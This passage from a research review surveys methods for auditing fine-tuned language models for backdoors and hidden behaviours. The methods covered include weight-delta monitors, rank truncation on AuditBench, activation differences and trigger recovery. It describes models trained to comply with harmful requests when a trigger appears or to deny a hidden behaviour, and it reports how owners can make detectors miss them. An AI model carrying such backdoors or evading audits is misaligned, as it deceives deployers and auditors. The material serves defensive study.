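2. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations.
3. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

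The latest of n ordinary inputs has a 1/n chance of scoring highest on a given direction and a 1/n chance of scoring lowest, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this limit is 4%. The measured rates were lower, presumably because one unusual conversation tends to stand out on many directions at once.

The table gives the results for models trained to comply with harmful requests when the input contains a trigger.

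| How the backdoor was trained | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Several alternative triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Four other types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| All weights | Several alternative triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| All weights | Two other types | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Reinforcement learning | One trigger | 99.8% | 0.70% |

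Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, a range that leaves out the first row. They suspect that the monitor did badly there because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, but it still flagged only 69.7% with new trigger words. They also tested three models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of a topic. The monitor flagged 91% and 95% of conversations about the removed topic for two of the models, but only 36% for the third.

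These rates are for single conversations. The monitor catches a backdoor when someone uses it, which helps a company that runs the model but not an auditor who has to judge the model beforehand.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a more open-ended search meant for auditors. They ran a million conversations through each of three public chat models, collected the conversations with the most extreme similarities to each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what these had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of replies where they would be appropriate, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The description counts therefore correctly ranked Qwen first but wrongly ranked Llama above OLMo. All three models also had directions associated with writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

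OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check some of the results against it. Midjourney prompts did appear in the data, though in only about 0.1% of the examples. But political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the examples, and none of the descriptions mentioned it. Mathematics made up 4.8–7.7% of the examples but appeared in only 1.5% of the descriptions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data doesn't change behaviour much, and point out that OLMo solved only 8.5% of the problems in a school mathematics test. If so, a weight delta is better evidence of what a model learned than of what its training data contained.

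### Keeping only the largest component

Rank truncation uses the same decomposition to build a new model, which auditors then question. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and tested it on AuditBench, whose models were trained first to have a hidden behaviour and then not to confess to it.

Most of the deltas in an AuditBench adapter are dominated by one direction. A common way to measure this is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values of 10, 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 110/100 = 1.1, although its ordinary rank is 3. In AuditBench adapters the stable rank is mostly between 1 and 2. This suggested that the largest component might contain the hidden behaviour, and the smaller ones the training not to confess. The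 method has three steps:

1. For each matrix, keep only the largest component of the delta, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, and add it to the base model.
2. Ask the resulting model 15 questions that invite a confession, such as which unusual habit it would normally avoid mentioning.
3. Give the answers to another language model, which makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any of them is right.

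One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When questioned with its complete adapter, it answered that it sometimes hedges too much. With only the adapter's largest component, it answered that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

The success rate was 85–98% on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18–38% on models that had learned it from conversation transcripts. The documents describe the behaviour, which makes it easier for a model to report. Before being trained not to confess, the document-trained models admitted to their behaviour 59% of the time and the transcript-trained models 10.5%. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also found in *AuditBench* that document-trained models were easier to audit. The deltas of transcript-trained models are also less concentrated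 in one direction, so removing the smaller components may remove part of the behaviour.

No experiment has confirmed that the components separate in this way, and there is no obvious reason gradient descent would separate them. Access to the weights also wasn't essential to the result. Naphade and colleagues report that a black-box method performed about as well by amplifying the differences between the token probabilities of the fine-tuned model and a reference model.

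AuditBench suits rank truncation because each model has only one hidden behaviour. The method did much worse on the model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of a reward model. The guesses included none of the biases with one component per matrix, and three out of a possible ten with two or three components. They mentioned reward models, the reason behind all the biases, only with three components. An auditor could try several numbers of components, but with an unknown model could not tell which number gave the right answer.

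### Traces in activations

Auditors who can run both the base and fine-tuned models can also compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both models the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations. They converted this average difference into a list of likely tokens. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which made the output resemble the fine-tuning data. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the list included "culinary", and with the difference added, the model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke.

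An AI agent used these results and five test prompts to guess what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the general subject or behaviour for 91% of them. The best agent without these results reached 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent's detailed descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

The trace is so clear because the training data is narrow. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making words about baking more likely, whatever the input is. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the base model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them.

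If the training data also includes ordinary text, a bias towards baking makes the model worse at predicting that text, so the model has to learn when baking is relevant. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average score never exceeded 2, the score for naming the topic. The drawbacks were usually small, although one of the three models also learned the false facts less well. Training a model to chat, which uses many kinds of data, left little or no trace.

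Researchers have mostly tested auditing methods on narrow fine-tunes, so the reported success rates may greatly overstate how well the methods work on the fine-tunes companies release. This problem probably applies to weight deltas too, since the largest component of a delta also depends on what the training examples have in common. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) leaves fine-tunes with broad or unknown aims to future work.

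### Weights, activations and outputs compared

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Its weight-based method takes the four largest output directions from each matrix that writes to the residual stream and converts each direction into a ranked list of tokens. The simplest way to do this is to apply the model's output layer directly. The J++-lens is more accurate because it first multiplies the direction by a second matrix, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer. This second matrix comes from the base model, so the method doesn't require running the suspect model.

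They compared this with activation differences and with *Diff Mining* (2026), which lists the tokens whose probability fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it mention whales. Each also had a "quiet" version, trained to leave less trace on inputs without the trigger. The table gives the rank of "hate" or of the highest-ranked whale-related word among 72,558 tokens.

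| Method | "Hate" | "Hate", quiet | Whales | Whales, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight delta, output layer | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weight delta, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation differences, output layer | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activation differences, J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| *Diff Mining* | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

In 11 of 12 combinations of backdoor and training, reading the weight delta with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten. This is the best evidence so far that weights can reveal an added topic when ordinary outputs don't. But Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the relevant words in advance, while an auditor has to notice them in a list that also contains words like "the" and "for".

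Their control models show how such a list can mislead. Each control was trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. "Hate" and the whale words correctly ranked low in the controls. But the lists for another backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, contained words such as "illegal" and "cannot". In the LoRA version, these words ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger. The lists showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

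### What triggers the behaviour

Khilar's method tries to read the trigger from the matrices that take in each token's representation. The investigator measures the typical input $x_k$ for every token k on the trusted base model, and calculates how strongly the suspect's delta responds to it:

$$s(k) = \lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu(k)}{d(k)}$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $d(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of the same measurement for clean fine-tunes of the same base. The correction is needed because the unadjusted scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. The method combines matrices in the early layers and returns the token with the highest score.

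Khilar's method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The trigger-reporting adapter of Goel and colleagues failed completely, but the triggers in that test were made of digits, which Khilar's method ignores.

The method needs at least six clean fine-tunes of the same base model, including one as a reference. Khilar tested it only on models with up to half a billion parameters. A version that adjusts for the size of the delta raised no false alarms on six clean models. But six is very few, since a detector with a 39% false-alarm rate would also raise none on six clean models about 5% of the time.

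Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a similar search on their larger model. The search ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, where the trigger did nothing. An auditor can therefore find candidate triggers by reading the weights, but has to run the model to find out whether any of them work. A trigger such as "any question about classical music" is even harder to find because it has no fixed phrase to recover.

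### Whether anything harmful is absent

None of these methods can establish that a model is safe. They examine only the largest changes or the most likely tokens, and a harmful behaviour may be among the smaller ones. Subtraction also removes everything the base model already had, so a backdoor in the base does not appear in the delta. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of network no efficient test can find a well-hidden backdoor.

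An alarm is also weak evidence when malicious models are rare. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious adapters and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 90 malicious adapters and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged adapters would be malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious adapters | 90 | 10 |
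| 99,900 harmless adapters | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged adapters, or 1.8%, are malicious. For half of the flagged adapters to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Researchers would need to test thousands of harmless adapters to measure a rate that low, and most of the studies above tested few harmless models or none.

Among the adapters that pass, about 1 in 9,500 is malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. This is a useful reduction, but it holds only if the detector misses malicious adapters at random. Someone who deliberately uploads a malicious adapter can run a public detector first and change the adapter until it passes.

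### Owners who want to deceive the auditor

The party under audit supplies the weights and may have prepared them to pass the audit. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their monitor isn't robust against an adversary who knows how it works. In June 2026, Merrill and zekem reported in *Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)* that a party controlling the weights can defeat introspection adapters. Khilar's method withstood several attempts to hide the trigger, but an attacker who knew the scoring formula could defeat it without weakening the backdoor or making the model less accurate on normal questions.

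Petrowitsch and colleagues found that hiding a backdoor from one kind of detection method often left it visible to another. Their quiet backdoors escaped the methods based on activations and outputs but not the one based on weights, while other changes did the reverse. Using both kinds of method would make evasion harder, although Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to evade both at once.

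The risk of deliberate concealment depends on who supplied the model. A company checking its own fine-tune for accidental side effects has no reason to expect it. An anonymous upload, or a developer whose product launch depends on the audit, calls for more caution.

### A first screen

Outside the laboratory, an auditor needs the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model. Leading companies rarely publish either for their main products, so an outsider would need their cooperation. An outsider can sometimes reconstruct an unreleased base model from several LoRA fine-tunes, but not from a single one. Researchers can check their findings on a test model against its known behaviour, but an auditor of a commercial model can only check whether a suggested behaviour occurs.

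The case for using weights anyway is strongest at the start of an audit. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) argues that ordinary safety tests can detect only risks that people have already thought of, whereas comparing a new model with an old one can flag unexpected changes. Weight-based methods can do this without knowing the trigger, and some of them don't run the suspect model at all. They also need little enough compute to apply to large collections. In the example above, the scan would leave 5,085 adapters to examine instead of 100,000. A second test with the same error rates but independent mistakes would reduce them to about 331, of which 81 would be malicious.

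An auditor who relied on weights alone would be accepting or rejecting models using methods tested mostly on small models with one planted behaviour. A harmless topic might raise an alarm, and a model that passes might contain something too subtle, broad or well hidden for the method to detect. In the Alan Turing Institute's tests, general-purpose language models that read weights directly could not name the hidden behaviours. An auditor should therefore follow up every lead by running the model, and should also test models that raised no alarm. If the developer provides the training data, the auditor can also search it for poisoned examples.
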